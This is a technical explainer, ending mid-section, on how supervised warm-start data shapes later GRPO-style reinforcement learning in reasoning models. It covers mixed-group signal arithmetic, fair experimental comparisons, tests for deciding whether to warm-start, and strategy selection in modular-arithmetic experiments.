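# How supervised warm-start data shapes later reinforcement learning in reasoning models

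## What a warm start is and what reinforcement learning does with it

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they give an answer. Developers usually train them in two stages. The model first imitates worked solutions (the warm start), then practises on problems whose answers a program can check (reinforcement learning). Two sets of worked solutions can be equally correct and produce equal scores after imitation, yet lead to very different scores after practice. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained copies of one small model on three such sets. All three copies scored about 80% after imitation. After practice on longer problems, they scored roughly 50%, 60% and 95%.

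### Imitation and practice

The process starts from a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carries on with the same prediction task on a small, chosen collection of examples. Each example pairs a problem *x* with a response *y*. In reasoning data the response is a reasoning trace, the written chain of thought, followed by the final answer. Another model, often a stronger one, usually writes the traces; researchers call it the data-generating model or the behaviour policy. In the notation of Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, SFT minimises

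$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the example's $t$-th token given the problem and all earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest on the tokens the model was least likely to write. The loss does not measure whether the answer is right. It also counts a token of algebra and a token of "let me check that again" in the same way, so the model learns the trace style (the method, the order and length of the steps, and the habits of checking and backtracking) along with the mathematics.

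An SFT stage that comes before reinforcement learning is a warm start, and the saved state of the model at its end is the checkpoint that goes forward. The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs problems and a checking program but no example solutions. The model writes a complete attempt, called a rollout, and the checker returns a reward *R* of 1 or 0. Training maximises the expected reward:

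$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

The two formulas differ most in where *y* comes from, which is the dataset in SFT and the model itself in RLVR. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the contrast exact by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. If the model reproduces the example word for word, the reward is one divided by the probability the model assigns to that example; otherwise it is zero. Less probable examples therefore earn larger rewards, so SFT can teach a model a solution it would hardly ever have written, whereas RLVR can only reward a solution after the model has sampled it.

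DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known product of this recipe. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a warm start on "thousands" of examples in a conversational style, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of each. (Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the first set at more than 100,000 examples, so even the size of the most famous warm start is unsettled.)

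Researchers score both stages with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* rollouts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a single problem on which each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, and a benchmark score is the average over problems. Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k scores. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half of the time. Their pass@8 scores are 50% and 99.6%, and reinforcement learning would affect them very differently.

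### Why a unanimous group teaches nothing

Most of the experiments on warm starts use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each problem GRPO samples a group of *G* rollouts and marks them on a curve. Rollout *i*, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantage more probable and those of rollouts with negative advantage less so.

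In a group of eight rollouts with one correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, which here is √7. With four correct and four wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing from the rewards, even though it has generated eight full solutions.

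A lone success gets a large advantage, but the update for a problem is largest when half the rollouts are correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when *k* of *G* rollouts are correct. In a group of eight, that is 0.33 for one success, 0.5 for an even split, and zero when all the rollouts succeed or all fail.

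How often, then, is a group mixed? If the rollouts are independent, all *G* succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a mixture is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate *p* | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
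| 0.9 | 57% | 81% |

The useful range of *p* is wide, but the signal falls quickly outside it. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Mixed Groups*, calculate that a group of eight is more likely mixed than not for any *p* between about 0.08 and 0.92. *DRIFT* (2026) requires at least 80% mixed groups, which narrows the range to 0.2 to 0.8. Below these ranges, the signal shrinks almost in proportion to *p*. At *p* = 0.01, a group would need about 69 rollouts for an even chance of containing at least one success, and at *p* = 0.0001 it would need nearly 7,000.

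Engineers can recover some of the signal with dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and draws new ones until the batch is full. When Duncun and colleagues tried it on a model with 7 billion parameters, it used 1.62 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO and raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 45.2 to 46.2. That is a lot of extra sampling for one point, and redrawing can't help with a problem that the model never solves.

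The formula has limits. Rollouts that share something outside the model can fail together, as when web searches all land on the same page and it lacks the answer, an example from Duncun and colleagues. Checker errors can also make a group look mixed when it isn't. If every solution in the group is correct, GRPO then penalises the ones marked wrong. According to *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a checker that wrongly flips 2% of its verdicts makes 15% of all-correct groups of eight look mixed, and one that flips 10% makes 57% look mixed.

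*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) traces the vanishing signal to the subtraction of the group mean, so it is not a feature of reinforcement learning in general. With a fixed scale of +1 for right and −1 for wrong, a group of eight failures still pushes the model away from those eight answers. But when correct solutions are very rare, this push gives little indication of how to reach them, because its expected value is proportional to the gradient of *p*, which equals *p* times an average over the correct rollouts.

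Many GRPO recipes also add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is commonly the SFT checkpoint itself, as in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026). When every response in a group gets the same reward, the rewards provide no learning signal, but the penalty still applies and pulls the model back towards the warm start.

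### Why the starting point lasts

GRPO can train only one of the two imaginary models with a pass@1 of 50%. The model that solves each problem half of the time produces mixed groups 99% of the time. The other, which always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, produces no mixed groups, so GRPO doesn't change it.

The same reasoning applies to methods of solution. Suppose that on some class of problems, method A succeeds 60% of the time and method B 95% of the time. After one warm start the model uses B in one in 1,000 rollouts and otherwise uses A, and after another it uses B in one in ten. The two models' accuracies are 60.0% and 63.5%, too close to tell apart on a small test. But B appears in 0.8% of the first model's groups of eight rollouts and in 57% of the second's. In the first model, nearly every update compares good attempts at A with bad ones, so the model gets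 better at A. In the second, more than half of the groups can compare A with B, and over many groups B earns a higher advantage on average. The model then uses B more often, so B appears in still more groups.

With unlimited sampling, the first model might find B too. But training runs are finite (Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps), and the opportunity to learn B also shrinks during training because, as the model improves at A, more groups come out entirely right and the signal that could have favoured B fades. In this sense, the outcome depends on the path training takes. Small differences in what the checkpoint samples determine which comparisons GRPO can make early on, which in turn determine what the model samples next.

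Some teams design the warm start around this arithmetic. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a project on turning questions into database queries, sampled 16 attempts at each training problem and picked out the problems on which all 16 failed. For these, it gave the trace-writing process privileged information so that the process could produce solutions the model had not found. For the easier problems, it kept the model's own correct traces. The purpose was to raise *p* from near zero before reinforcement learning began.

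### "Cold start" has two opposite meanings

The experimental papers use the word "cold" in two senses. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), uses both within a few lines. The "cold start phase" is the unstable beginning of reinforcement learning from a base model, and "cold-start data" are the SFT examples that DeepSeek added to avoid it. Many later papers adopted the second usage. In *InftyThink+* (2026), for instance, a run "without cold start" is a run without SFT.

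Others use "cold start" to mean the reverse, reinforcement learning without SFT first. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the sister model that skipped SFT, as the product of "a cold-start approach", and Kmainasi and colleagues also call their runs without SFT "cold-start". This sense is the older one. Ding (2017) used it in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient* for a method that had the advantage of needing no warm-start training. The claim that "cold start helps" can therefore mean either that SFT helps or that skipping it does. The term "warm start", meaning the SFT stage before reinforcement learning, avoids this ambiguity.

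### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Because the result depends on the path training takes, almost any difference between two pipelines can be mistaken for an effect of the data. To attribute a difference in results to the example solutions, both pipelines must start from the same base model, since it sets the initial success rates, and each stage must use the same problems in both pipelines. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* by varying the solution paths over a fixed set of problems and then running identical reinforcement learning on every model.

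SFT budgets are hard to equalise when trace lengths differ, because matching the number of examples leaves the number of tokens unequal. Two thousand traces of 8,000 tokens, for example, contain eight times as much text as two thousand traces of 1,000 tokens. Matching tokens instead means the dataset with longer traces has fewer problems. Either choice is acceptable, but a paper has to state which one it uses.

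A comparison of warm starts should use the same reinforcement learning recipe for each, and that recipe should work. In the main setting of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the best warm start finished with a training reward of 97% and the runner-up with 60%. When they raised the learning rate fivefold and changed nothing else, both finished at 54%. An experimenter who tried only the higher rate would have concluded that the choice between those two sets of examples made no difference.

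Whether models are equal after SFT also depends on the test. The three models that tied at about 80% were tested on short problems like those in their training examples. Before reinforcement learning, they already scored 25%, 57% and 47% on the longer problems that would come up in it, and the model at 47% later finished well ahead of the other two. Scores after reinforcement learning must come from held-out problems for a similar reason. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports three 300-step GRPO runs with the same settings but different starting points: the base model, a checkpoint trained on an expert's solutions, and a checkpoint trained on written critiques. The run from the expert-solution checkpoint earned more training reward than the run from the base model but did no better on validation tasks. The design is right, but with one run per starting point the result is only suggestive.

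The remaining factor is the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples and the sampling of rollouts. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a single SFT recipe with only the seed changed and found a training variance about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show. *MLToolBench* (2026) includes three reinforcement learning runs from one shared SFT checkpoint, with success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of one point. That standard deviation is small, but it leaves out the variation between SFT runs, which matters most for comparing warm-start datasets. Each dataset therefore needs several SFT runs, each followed by its own reinforcement learning run, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues did three.

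Whether three seeds are enough depends on the size of the gap. The standard formula for comparing two averages gives a rough estimate of how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If results have a standard deviation of five points across seeds, detecting a five-point gain takes about 16 seeds per group, a three-point gain 44, and a two-point gain 99. The gap of more than 35 points between the best warm start and the rest in *Select and Improve* is too large for any plausible noise to explain. Many published gaps are far smaller. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, training on examples with added solution paths led to 76.95% after GRPO, while training on the benchmark's own solutions led to 76.87%, each averaged over five runs. Even with a standard deviation of only one point, confirming that difference would take about 2,500 runs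 per group.

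## Deciding whether to warm-start at all

Warm-start data takes effort to build, and it teaches the model patterns that reinforcement learning then strengthens. Some base models learn well from rewards alone and end up performing worse if SFT comes first. Others earn so little reward without SFT that they don't improve. A developer can usually find out which kind of model they have before writing any examples.

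### R1-Zero and the purpose of R1's first dataset

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, made skipping SFT a serious option. DeepSeek started from its 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3, and gave it a short template with separate tags for the reasoning and the answer. It then trained the model with GRPO, using simple rules to check the answer and the tags. According to DeepSeek's technical report, accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The traces grew longer, and the model began to check and revise its work without any SFT examples of doing so.

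The 15.6% solve rate helps explain the result. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, about 74% of groups of eight attempts will contain both correct and incorrect answers. On problems of that difficulty, GRPO could therefore compare correct and incorrect answers in most groups from the first step.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, however, because they lacked a clear layout and often switched languages partway through a solution. Rewarding correct answers does not discourage either problem. For R1, DeepSeek therefore collected a small set of long traces, some from R1-Zero, had people tidy them, and gave each one a fixed layout with a summary at the end. DeepSeek also intended these examples to steady early reinforcement learning.

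The dataset solved only part of the problem, so DeepSeek still had to add a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. Guo and colleagues also report that the first warm-started checkpoint followed instructions better than R1-Zero but did worse on AIME, which they attribute to the small size of the dataset. Later training stages made up the loss. DeepSeek's warm start was therefore at least as much about readable traces as about higher scores.

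### Runs that failed without a warm start

The clearest failure of RL without a warm start comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to use the least powerful tool that can complete a task. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it, and three had more authority than the task needed. When the researchers applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, the reward quickly fell to almost zero and stayed there. When they first fine-tuned the model on 1,994 example conversations, the reward during GRPO rose steadily to near its maximum.

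Yang and colleagues suggest that the original model couldn't write valid tool calls or keep up a multi-turn exchange, so it had almost no successes to learn from. Their reward scheme is consistent with this explanation. A rollout earned 1 for finishing the task with low-privilege tools, −1 for turning to a high-privilege tool too early, and 0.1 if it did neither. If all eight rollouts in a group fail to make a valid call, they all earn about 0.1, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

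But the training settings allow another explanation. Responses had a limit of 2,048 tokens and began to lose reward after 1,280, which is very little for a model that Alibaba trained to think at length. The model may have reached the limit before it called a tool, and the examples may have helped by teaching it to think more briefly. If so, a higher limit might have worked as well as a warm start.

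*InftyThink+* describes a different kind of failure. The method trains a model to reason in rounds, ending each with a summary. The model begins the next round with only the problem and that summary. The warm start teaches this format, including new tokens that mark where a summary begins and ends. In a run without the warm start, the reward rose at first, then dropped sharply after the middle of training. At the same time, entropy (the randomness of the model's output) rose sharply and accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell. A repeat run collapsed in the same way, whereas the warm-started run kept improving.

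The paper's explanation is that a model without SFT rarely writes well-formed summaries, which makes the reward sparse and noisy. That is hard to reconcile with a reward that rose for so long. The plots are also labeled "vanilla RL", and elsewhere in the paper "vanilla" means ordinary single-pass reasoning, which needs no summaries. So the two runs are good evidence that training without a warm start can become unstable late on, but they don't establish the cause.

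*InftyThink+* also tested replacing the model's summaries with ones from a separate model. After SFT alone, this raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, it lowered the score from 50.9% to 48.4%. The SFT warm start taught the model to produce summaries, and reinforcement learning then taught it to produce ones it could use.

### Runs that a warm start made worse

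The best-known evidence against warm starts comes from Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They trained ten base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, and all ten improved. They then fine-tuned one of the ten, Mistral-Small-24B, on OpenHermes-2.5, a general set of instructions and responses. They saved several checkpoints and trained each one with the same reinforcement learning on about 8,000 of the harder problems from the MATH dataset. Each SFT step used 512 examples. The average in the table covers six mathematics benchmarks, three of which have their own columns.

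| SFT steps | Examples seen | Average after RL | GSM8K (easy) | MATH500 | AMC 2023 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49.6 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 48.2 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| 20 | 10,240 | 44.6 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| 200 | 102,400 | 38.9 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 26.9 |
| 1,000 | 512,000 | 34.4 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 18.1 |
| 2,000 | 1,024,000 | 33.5 | 89.8 | 49.0 | 20.3 |
| 4,000 | 2,048,000 | 34.0 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 21.6 |

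Ten steps of SFT did almost no harm. Twenty steps, about a fortieth of one pass through the dataset, lowered the score by five points, and a thousand lowered it by fifteen. The drop was small on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and severe on competition problems. Even the worst checkpoints beat the untrained model's 27.6, so SFT reduced the gain from reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it.

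The small drop at ten steps may be partly an artefact of scoring. The AIME score in the zero-step row comes from one attempt per problem, while most of the other rows have AIME scores that could only be averages over several attempts. Zeng and colleagues also report an averaged AIME score for the zero-step model. Using it lowers that model's overall average to 49.0 and reduces the ten-step drop from 1.4 points to 0.8. This change is far too small to explain the larger drops.

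Zeng and colleagues got a similar result with about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, so the OpenHermes result probably isn't due only to that dataset having little to do with competition mathematics. SFT on the short solutions raised accuracy at once, but after reinforcement learning the models finished below the one that had skipped SFT, and the model with 500 SFT steps finished below the one with 100. When Mistral-Small-24B went through reinforcement learning without SFT, the share of its responses with verification or backtracking rose from nearly zero to about half. These habits developed less after SFT on the short solutions. The responses suggest that SFT had taught the model to go straight to the answer, and that reinforcement learning did not fully undo this.

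Neither dataset contained long reasoning traces, which Zeng and colleagues suggest might avoid the problem. Their experiments are therefore more direct evidence against ordinary instruction tuning before reinforcement learning than against the kind of warm start that R1 had.

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, found that SFT did harm even with long traces. They trained vision-language models on reasoning traces built with the help of DeepSeek-R1. SFT helped models that had trouble following instructions to reason, but it often made reasoning worse overall, and SFT followed by GRPO also hurt performance. Reinforcement learning alone did better, beating recent baselines by at least 2% on average across a range of mathematics tasks.

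Chen and colleagues blame "pseudo aha moments", in which a model copies the wording of an aha moment (stopping, noticing a problem and changing course) without the reasoning behind it. An earlier version of the paper used the broader term "pseudo reasoning paths" for imitated traces that resemble those of a model trained by reinforcement learning but are long, hesitant, uninformative and often wrong. The source of the traces may also have contributed, because R1 reads only text and had to reason from descriptions of the images, while the models that copied it had to work from the images themselves.

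Pseudo aha moments are hard to spot by searching for words such as "wait" or "recheck". Zeng and colleagues found that such words stayed rare throughout training in one of their models, even as a stronger model reading the full traces identified more and more checking. A model can also use these words without checking anything, so a better test is whether it ever catches a mistake in the passage.

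### The same recipe on different tasks

In *AdaReasoner*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested one training method on several tasks and found that a warm start helped with some and hurt with others. They trained two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to use tools that, for example, locate objects, crop images or find paths. Their warm-start examples followed a hand-designed plan for each task and included some failed tool calls and corrections. The table gives scores with and without the warm start, after reinforcement learning with tools.

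| Task | 3B, RL only | 3B, warm start + RL | 7B, RL only | 7B, warm start + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial planning (VSP) | 35.1 | 94.7 | 73.2 | 97.6 |
| Harder spatial planning (VSPO) | 29.1 | 84.7 | 59.7 | 85.1 |
| Jigsaw (COCO images) | 43.0 | 94.8 | 72.3 | 96.6 |
| Jigsaw (BLINK) | 47.3 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 96.0 |
| Questions about screens (GUIChat) | 89.6 | 85.5 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Acting on web pages (WebMMU) | 72.2 | 81.7 | 88.6 | 82.3 |

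The warm start produces large gains on planning and jigsaw tasks, especially for the smaller model. These tasks need several tool calls in the right order, such as finding the obstacles, planning a path, drawing it and checking it. A model that has never seen the sequence is unlikely to produce all of it by chance. Questions about a screen usually need only a closer look at the right region, and on these the warm start lowered both models' scores by about four points. On WebMMU it helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one, so whether a warm start helps can depend on the model as well as the task.

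Scores measured right after SFT would have been a poor guide to the final results. The warm start lowered the 3B model's WebMMU score from 55.9 to 44.7, but after RL that model scored almost ten points higher than its counterpart without SFT.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues gave the 7B model warm-start examples for jigsaws only, then reinforcement learning on all the tasks, and tested it with tools whose names and descriptions had changed. On five of six benchmarks, it scored lower than the model without SFT. Even on COCO jigsaws, the task the examples covered, it scored 59.2 against 66.1. The researchers then replaced the tool names in the examples with random strings and reworded the descriptions, so the model had to read what each tool did instead of associating a task with a particular word. After the same reinforcement learning, this version beat the model without SFT on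 all six benchmarks and scored 90.6 on COCO jigsaws. The new names at test time put the first version at a disadvantage, but the comparison still shows how much a superficial feature of the examples can matter.

### What separates the cases

Much depends on whether the base model already earns reward on the problems planned for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's base model did, and so did most of the models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. An exception was Mistral-7B, an older and weaker model, which broke down on hard MATH problems, producing longer and longer responses with no gain in accuracy. Zeng and colleagues dealt with this by changing the problems. On an easier set, the same model's GSM8K score rose from 21.2 to 75.0 without any SFT. (Many of its responses were still incoherent and in a mixture of languages, so the score didn't make it a good reasoner.)

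Reinforcement learning also needs correct rollouts whose reasoning is worth reinforcing. Each BLINK jigsaw question has two options, so the 3B model's 48.7% accuracy before training is about chance. Guessing produces plenty of groups with both correct and wrong rollouts, but the correct ones are no better reasoned than the wrong ones. After reinforcement learning without a warm start, the model's accuracy was 47.3%, still about chance.

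An unfamiliar output format is another common obstacle, and often an easier one to remove. When Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any response that failed to put its answer in a box, training collapsed for Llama-3.1-8B. Without that rule, and with a simpler prompt, the model's average score rose from 10.6 to 22.0. For tool calls, the model does have to learn the format, because a program must be able to run them, but this may not take long. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, fine-tuned a Llama model on a card game and found that format errors leveled off by checkpoint 50 of about 1,600. A later section describes a warm start that used only eight examples and taught only form.

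Finally, the more the examples differ from the model's own habits, the more SFT has to overwrite. That is worthwhile when the model has no workable habit, as with the planning tasks in *AdaReasoner*, but not when it would have developed a better habit by itself, as Mistral-Small-24B did with checking. This explanation fits the results above, but none of these studies varied how much the examples differed from the model's habits while holding everything else fixed.

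### Testing the base model first

A developer can check the first two conditions in an afternoon by sampling eight rollouts for each of about 200 problems intended for reinforcement learning, using the same prompt, tools, token limit and checker as in the planned run. The developer then counts how many rollouts hit the token limit, how many contain an answer the checker can read, how many of those answers are right, and how many groups are mixed. With 200 groups, the estimated share of mixed groups is accurate to within about seven percentage points.

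These counts have to be interpreted together. Suppose the checker can parse only 10% of the answers, and half of those are right. The success rate is then 5%, and about a third of groups are mixed. If the checker could parse every answer and half were still right, 99% of groups would be mixed. The model in this example needs help with the format and may not need any math training.

| What the sample shows | What to try first |
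|---|---|
| Most answers readable, most groups mixed | Reinforcement learning without a warm start |
| Few answers readable, but many of those right | A simpler prompt or a more tolerant checker, then a very short warm start on format |
| Many rollouts cut off | A higher token limit |
| Most answers readable, most groups entirely wrong | Easier problems, or a warm start that shows a workable method |
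| Most answers readable, most groups entirely right | Harder problems |

There is no proven cut-off for "most", but the arithmetic of GRPO suggests that half is a reasonable minimum and 80% is comfortable. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues started reinforcement learning from many checkpoints of the same SFT run. It restored abilities that SFT had eroded only when the starting checkpoint earned reward on roughly 40% to 80% of attempts. That range is a rough guide, because they used PPO rather than GRPO and tested a single card game. On multiple-choice problems, mixed groups are weak evidence unless the success rate is also clearly above chance.

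Sampling the base model shows only whether learning can begin. The runs without SFT in *InftyThink+* would probably have passed this test, since their reward rose at first, but they collapsed much later. Teams should therefore continue a pilot run well past the early gains and monitor entropy and the share of responses that hit the token limit. R1-Zero would have passed too, but its traces were unpleasant to read. If people will have to use the traces, someone should read a few dozen from the pilot.

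If the pilot doesn't settle whether to warm-start, the developer can run a second pilot from a checkpoint with a very short warm start and compare the results on held-out problems. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, ten steps of SFT on a poorly matched dataset lowered the score by about a point, so a brief trial with better examples is a small risk.

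## Choosing which solution methods the examples show

A developer who uses a warm start also has to choose which solution method its examples show. Most problems have several correct solutions, and a program that checks only the final answer accepts them all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared three warm starts whose datasets differed only in the solution method. Their scores tied at about 80% and then diverged widely.

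### One problem, two methods

The researchers disguised simple arithmetic to create a task that the base model had no default way of solving. The numbers run from 0 to 10 and wrap around, so 10 + 3 gives 2 (this system is the finite field GF(11)). Each problem first gives the eleven numbers new names, e0 to e10, in a random order, and the model has to decode the names before it can calculate.

The problems come in two types. An evaluation problem gives a starting value and a list of steps and asks for the result. An inversion problem gives the steps and the result and asks for the starting value. In one of the paper's inversion problems, e8 stands for 3, e4 for 1 and e7 for 10. Someone adds e8 to an unknown *x*, then adds e4, and gets e8. The two methods find *x* like this:

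| Forward | Backward |
|---|---|
| Apply the steps to *x*: *x* + 3, then *x* + 3 + 1 | Start from the result: 3 |
| Set the total equal to the result: *x* + 4 = 3 | Undo the second step: 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Solve: *x* = −1, which wraps around to 10 | Undo the first step: 2 − 3 = −1, which wraps around to 10 |
| Translate back: e7 | Translate back: e7 |

Backward reasoning needs only one calculation at each step, while forward reasoning carries an unknown through the steps to form an equation. The two methods work about equally well for a problem with two additions, but the equation becomes much easier to get wrong when there are eight steps and some are multiplications.

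On evaluation problems, forward reasoning has the advantage instead. Another of the paper's examples starts from 7, adds 3, adds 10 and multiplies by 4. Forward reasoning gets 10, then 9, then the answer, 3. Backward reasoning has to treat the answer as an unknown *x* and undo the steps in reverse order, which gives 3*x* − 10 − 3. (Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which wraps around to 1.) It then has to set this expression equal to 7 and solve for *x*.

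Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of two to five steps, with the two types equally likely. One dataset showed only forward solutions, another showed only backward solutions, and the third used one of the two methods at random for each problem. They then trained each model with GRPO on 1,024 problems of six to nine steps, with eight rollouts per group. They ran the whole sequence with three seeds.

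### Three ways to score 80%

After SFT, the forward-only model solved nearly all short evaluation problems but only 60–65% of short inversion problems. The backward-only model solved nearly all the inversion problems but only 55–60% of the evaluation problems. All three models, including the mixed one, averaged about 80%. The mixed model picked a method at random, so half the time it used the suitable one, which almost always worked, and half the time the awkward one, which worked about 60% of the time.

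The three models therefore failed in different places. Each single-method model had a type of problem on which it was weak and had no alternative. The mixed model's failures were spread over both types, and on any problem another attempt might use the better method. The longer problems made the difference plain:

| Examples | Problem type | 6–9 steps, after SFT | 6–9 steps, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
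| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Mixed | Evaluation | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Mixed | Inversion | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The single-method models scored low overall, 58.3% for forward and 50.8% for backward, because each was nearly perfect on one type and failed on the other.

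With eleven possible answers, a blind guess is right 9% of the time, and on long problems the awkward method did hardly better. If most of its right answers were lucky, they contained no better reasoning than the wrong ones for GRPO to reinforce, as with the jigsaw questions in *AdaReasoner*. That would explain why hundreds of training steps moved its scores on long problems by less than half a point.

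### How reinforcement learning sorts the methods

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out how GRPO treats any feature of a rollout, such as the use of a particular method. Suppose that *n* of the *G* rollouts for a problem succeed, and that the feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO then pushes the feature up or down in proportion to

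$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

which is the feature's share of the successes minus its share of the failures.

On a long evaluation problem, the mixed model might make four forward attempts, all correct, and four backward attempts, all wrong. Forward reasoning's share of the correct attempts minus its share of the wrong ones is then 4/4 − 0/4 = +1, so GRPO makes forward reasoning more likely. On a long inversion problem, all four forward attempts might fail while two of four backward attempts succeed. The difference is then 0/2 − 4/6 = −0.67, so GRPO makes forward reasoning less likely. Because the two types of problem are worded differently, the model can learn to reason forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems.

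Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. They used a simple classifier to identify the method in each rollout and found that selection took only about 40 training steps. Selection requires examples of more than one method, because the single-method models had no alternatives to choose from.

The researchers distinguish strategy selection from strategy improvement, in which the model gets better at a method it already uses. The backward-only model's rise from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems came only from improvement, since that model had no choice of method. Improvement continued long after selection had finished, and it needed harder problems. When the researchers ran GRPO on problems of two to five steps instead, the backward-only model's score on long inversion problems fell to 25.6%. The mixed model still rose from 47.0% to 60.0% overall on long problems, because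 it could select among its methods without getting better at them. It scored 91.5% on evaluation problems, almost matching the forward-only model's 91.7% after the same training.

The paper attributes the gains mainly to selection and less to improvement, but its figures suggest that the two are hard to rank. The mixed model reached 95.7% on long problems by both selecting and improving its methods. If it had chosen perfectly between its methods but never improved them, it would have scored about 68%, the average of 97.1% and 38.9%. If it had improved both methods fully but kept choosing at random, it would have scored about 55%. Both estimates use each method's success rate from the single-method models.

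Strategy amplification, in which a pattern of reasoning becomes much more common during reinforcement learning, turned out to be a by-product of the mix of training problems. The researchers changed the GRPO mix so that 75% or 90% of the problems were evaluation problems. Accuracy still became nearly perfect, and the share of forward reasoning rose to match the share of evaluation problems. A surge in backtracking or checking during training may also come from the problem mix, so a developer should check which problems the habit grew on before concluding that it is generally useful.

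The main result also held in the slightly larger field GF(13). The mixed model came close to a perfect score even when the GRPO problems had up to 15 steps.

### When one format takes over

Sorting is not the only possible outcome. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch so that the full contents of the training data were known. The data included solutions to mathematics problems in three formats. Solutions in TinyGSM are Python functions, those in OpenMathInstruct1 include code between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose. The models saw these examples during pretraining, with no separate SFT stage, so the study is only indirect evidence about warm starts. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on the school word problems in GSM8K, mostly with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO.

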